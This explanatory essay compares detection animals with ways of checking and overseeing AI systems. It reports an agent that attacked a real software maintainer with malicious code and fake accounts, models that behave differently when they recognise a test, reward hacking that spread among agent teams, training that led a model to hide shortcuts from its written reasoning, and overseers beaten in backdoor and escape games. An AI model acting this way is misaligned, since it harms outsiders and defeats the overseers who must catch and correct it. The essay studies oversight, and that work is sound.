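Seeded cases measure a system's average performance, but sometimes people can check each answer directly. The best examples come from mathematics. In an early one, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

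People can check an AI system's proof in Lean without knowing how the system found it or being able to predict that it would succeed, just as a falconer can see that a falcon has landed on a grouse. The program that checks the proof is far simpler than the AI system, and it would reject a proof with a gap however convincing the proof looked. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the original problem, but that is usually much easier than solving the problem.

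Laboratory tests are slower and more expensive. Suppose an AI system designs proteins to bind to a target, such as a molecule involved in a disease, and a laboratory finds that 11% of them bind to it.

At that rate, a laboratory has to test about nine designs to find one that binds. That predictive value would be far too low for choosing people for surgery, but it may be good enough for research, where a failed design wastes only one test. APOPO accepts many false alerts from its rats for the same reason. However, the 11% does not show how many good designs the system discarded, and a protein that binds to its target may still be useless as a medicine.

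Other checks are easy to run but incomplete. Programmers often test code by running it on a set of inputs and comparing the results with the correct ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had AI models add backdoors, hidden flaws that an attacker can trigger, to programs. A backdoor counted as successful only if the program still passed all of its original tests but gave the wrong result on an input the attacker chose. Passing ordinary tests therefore does not rule out such a backdoor, just as finding nine of ten targets in a certification test does not show that a dog can recognise TNT.

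Much of what people ask AI systems for has no such check. If a model recommends an economic policy, people may wait years for the outcome, and even then they won't know what would have happened otherwise. A long report might contain hundreds of claims, and checking each one might take longer than writing the report. People may then ask another AI model to judge the work.

### When only another model can judge

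The judge may be weaker than the model it oversees, perhaps because people have had longer to test it and trust it more. Engels and colleagues studied how well this works by having models play four games against each other. In each game, one side tried to get away with something and the other tried to stop it. The researchers gave each model separate ratings for the two roles, using the Elo system from chess. They compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. A difference of 400 points between two players means that the weaker one should win about one game in 11:

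chance that the weaker player wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(400/400)) ≈ 9%

A weaker overseer can do better than this if the game favours its role. Engels and colleagues estimated the overseer's chances when the other model's general rating was 400 points higher.

| Game | What the overseer does | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Reads a debate between two models and decides which side is correct | 51.7% |
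| Mafia | Works out through discussion which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Inspects a program for a hidden flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to keep an AI system from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

These estimates allow for oversight in several steps. A trusted model checks one that is slightly stronger, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next. The researchers calculated the number of steps that gave the best chance of success. Smaller steps are easier, but more are needed, and all have to succeed. Five steps that each have a 90% chance of success will all succeed only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Searching a minefield with several dogs is different, because each extra dog gives people another chance to find a mine. In the chain of models, an untrustworthy model that passes the check becomes the overseer in the next step.

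Debate did much better than the other games. On one set of questions, stronger judges were more accurate, while stronger debaters were no better at defeating the judge. This is encouraging for oversight by debate, because it suggests that improving the judge helps more than improving the debaters hurts. But on another set of questions, neither role improved much with ability. The debaters were also always on opposite sides, and Engels and colleagues point out that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

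The 10% estimate for backdoors calls for more caution because it presumably comes from extending the trend to attackers stronger than any in the experiment. In the experiment itself, even the strongest attackers won only slightly more than half their games against the weakest overseers. More capable attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they were better at hiding the ones that did.

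The wargames are even weaker evidence. A third model narrated the story and decided whether the AI system had escaped, so the result depended on that model's judgment of what was plausible. A model that can describe an escape in a story may not be able to carry one out.

People could still copy one feature of the backdoor game in real work. The researchers knew which input triggered each backdoor, so they could tell when an overseer had missed it. A company that uses one model to review another's code could plant flaws in some of the programs and count how many the reviewer finds. If the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones, the company would have an estimate of the reviewer's hit rate, as the hospital has for its screening system.

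## Where the comparison with AI fails

The hospital's scan-screening system is about as close to a detection dog as an AI system gets. It takes one kind of input and can only flag it or not, so the staff can test it much as they would test a dog. The comparison is much weaker for the many AI systems that now work as agents. In these systems, a general-purpose model plans a task, writes and runs software, and continues for hours with little supervision.

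### Models that recognise a test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but AISI had deliberately left the exercise connected to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

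Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. The researchers returned to the point just before the model submitted the code, with a simulator in place of the internet. They edited the summary of earlier work that served as the model's memory, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet with 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section instructing it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

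The same researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of this kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in at most 8% of runs.

These rates are hard to interpret because the models often suspected that something was artificial. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. If it attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt, 32% may overestimate how often it would attack in real work. Anthropic's newer models attacked in 1% of runs or fewer, but that may be an underestimate, because they suspected far more often than Mythos 5 that someone was testing whether they would behave. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether these models are better behaved or just better at recognising the test.

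A good test result is less informative when the model can recognise the test. Suppose a model attacks in none of 300 independent runs. If it never recognised the test, we can be 95% confident that its true attack rate is below 1%. But if it recognised the test in 80% of the runs, and always behaves well when it does, only the other 60 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't, and an attack rate of nearly 5% in those conditions is still plausible. If it recognises every test, more runs won't help.

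Nobody knows how to measure that 80% reliably, either. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it answered correctly 45% of the time. The question itself may have suggested the idea, so the share of runs in which recognition affected its behaviour could be much lower than 45%.

Seeded items have the same weakness. A scan classifier cannot tell that it is being tested, but a general model that reviews code might recognise that a flaw was planted and work more carefully for the rest of the session. Its measured hit rate would then be too high.

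The best reply is that dogs do something similar. Gazit's dogs always found explosives on one path and never on another, so a test on the first path would have been a poor guide to their work on the second. Handlers respond by planting targets where the dog normally works. Developers can copy test cases from real tasks and mix them into a model's ordinary workload. They can also check whether the model can tell the tests from real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check, using simulated research work inside an AI company.

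The comparison with dogs holds only partly. Gazit's dogs needed several sessions to learn which path was empty, whereas a language model can infer from one implausible detail that it is being tested, even in a scenario it has never seen before.

The July incident also shows the opposite mistake, which has no real counterpart in dogs. Mythos 5 treated real people as part of a test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when the model has written that its surroundings are simulated.

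### A second dog and a second copy

When a second dog searches a minefield, it brings a different nose and a different history. Its misses still overlap with the first dog's, but a second copy of an AI model has the same training and the same internal settings as the first. One way to express the overlap is to convert a group of n judges, whose errors have an average correlation of r, into an equivalent number of independent ones:

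effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), ten copies of a small model bet on the answers to factual questions. The correlation between their errors was 0.70, so the ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Forty copies did no better, because the effective number of forecasters can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 1.43 here. Ten models from different families would be worth about 2.2.

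The questions in that experiment were designed to catch common misconceptions, which may have made the overlap larger than usual. But leading models from different companies share errors too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. A majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time if the errors had been independent, but it was right 93.3% of the time. Voting therefore removed roughly a sixth of the average model's errors instead of three-quarters.

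This may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance.

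*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises the fair objection that if some questions are harder than others, models will fail on the same ones without having anything special in common, just as two dogs may both miss a deeply buried mine. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, using weaker models' results as the measure, and the correlation among the leading models hardly changed. But strong models may find different questions hard than weak models do. The cause matters little to someone relying on a second model's opinion, because an error that both models make goes unnoticed either way.

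How much models' errors overlap also depends on the task. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), three leading models checked research reports and code against lists of requirements. On average, 16% of their errors overlapped for reports and 21% for code. That may be close to chance, since two models that were each wrong on 28% of items would have an overlap of 16% if their errors were independent.

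Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested something closer to the two-dog procedure, with 150 errors planted in 30 programs and documents. Two reviews by the model that wrote the programs and documents found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the different model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining two different models.

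APOPO's rats also shared many mistakes, so animals and AI differ here in degree. The difference is still large enough that the same answer from ten copies of a model should count as little more evidence than the answer from one.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams can also copy one another's behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong and correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to report any task they could not complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated after the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

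Catching cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats in the record cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, and other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating also varied by task. About a third of the agents in the networks worked on a second programming problem, and none of them cheated.

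Dog handlers limit this kind of influence by having the second dog search in a different pattern, so it doesn't follow the first dog's trail. Some of Vaid's results suggest that a similar separation works for AI. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on their next problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had not. When a fresh agent took over the next problem with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A company could also keep reviewing agents from seeing one another's verdicts, though it would lose some of the benefit of having them work as a team.

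### Training away the signs

A handler can learn something from a long sniff even when the dog doesn't alert. People who oversee AI models have a potentially richer source of information, because many models write out their reasoning before they answer, though training can change what they write.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

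Google's fuller safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the same run. If the number of shortcuts rose by as much, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was more than half solved. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. However, both the model and the run were small, and the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts at the end.

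Google gives this result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A dog trainer who rewards only the final alert follows the same rule, perhaps without thinking about it. This may not be enough for AI, because Vaid cites a 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which penalising only a model's final actions also led it to conceal what it was doing. Sniffing is harder to train away than written reasoning, since a dog can't smell a target without sniffing, whereas a model may not need to write down every step.

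An AI's written reasoning can mislead an overseer even when nobody has penalised that reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably have missed a similar incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning made its actions look harmless.

### One skill and a known reward

A handler knows what a detection dog is working for, because the handler carries the food or the ball. A dog too eager for its ball may give false alerts, but it can do little else to get it.

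Mythos 5's motive may have been nearly as simple. Järviniemi and colleagues think it was probably trying to complete its task, although they acknowledge that this is difficult to establish. Their evidence is how it argued. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often answered that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that allowed the model to continue. They suspect that training had favoured reasoning that helps to finish tasks, but they lacked the information to check. Anthropic investigated its training and could not identify a single root cause.

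If this explanation is right, the model differs from a dog more in what it can do to reach its goals than in the goals themselves. Michell's merlins also found a shortcut when they learned to wait for the lark to drop into cover, which led to some poor flying. Mythos 5 wrote malware, invented people and tried to trick other programmers' AI assistants.

The breadth of what an AI agent can do undermines certification. An assessor can count a dog's misses and false alerts, but nobody could list everything an agent with internet access might do wrong, and a high score on one task is weak evidence of how the agent will do on others. Asking the agent whether an action would be harmful doesn't reliably show whether it will take that action. In one study, six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they had said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person.

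Much of the comparison holds again if people narrow the agent's job. A hospital could show a general model one scan at a time, accept only "flag" or "pass", and give it no access to anything else. Its mistakes would again be misses and false alerts, and the hospital could estimate the rate of both, although the model might still recognise a seeded scan. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in its cyber tests. But people use agents largely because they can do many things without step-by-step instructions, so narrowing the job makes them less useful.

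### What is easier with software

Researchers can rerun an AI model from the same point with one thing changed, which they can't do with an animal. AISI did something close to this with Mythos 5. For each of ten models, the researchers ran nine versions of the edited summary 25 times each from the same point. Nobody could do this with the Mozambican mine dog after it missed the mine, and Pfungst had to work with a horse that got tired and remembered earlier trials.

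The replay wasn't exact. The researchers worked from a summary instead of the full record and removed misleading words such as "persona" from it. They also used a simulator, which GPT-6 Astra recognised too often for its results to be usable in the main analysis. Replay can usually be exact with a scan classifier, because running the same program on the same scan gives the same answer.

Software also makes large experiments possible. Lit's study of handlers' expectations had 18 dog teams, and she could not recruit more afterward. Vaid's experiments had 20,111 agents, which let him change a single label in the record and measure its effect alone. More than 16,000 of these agents were copies of the same model, so the study is closer to testing one dog 16,000 times than to testing 16,000 dogs. In this case the sameness helps the overseer, because a fault found in one copy is present in all of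 them and the developer can correct them all at once, whereas handlers have to certify every dog separately.

AI developers also have the advantage of complete logs, because they can store everything an agent does and search it later. Police in New South Wales did not record the people their dogs sniffed but did not flag, and demining organisations often learn of a miss only when someone steps on a mine. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches of such logs. The first covered about 141,000 records of cyber tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems, but it left out a set of records that contained a fourth. The second covered about 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring,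 but Claude may have overlooked incidents that other Claude models had described as harmless. Planting invented incidents among the records would help to show how many it misses.

Researchers can partly see inside a model. Vaid trained a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect whether a small open model was treating cheating as permitted. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant that the instructions allowed cheating, the model scored 0.49 after seeing a cheat labeled as accepted and 0.35 after the same cheat without a label. The margins of error overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the label registered as permission.

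Probes may also share the weakness of a second opinion, which can repeat the errors of the first. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims and compared probes of their internal activity with their written answers. The probes' errors were at least as correlated across models as the errors in the answers, and they were harder to detect.
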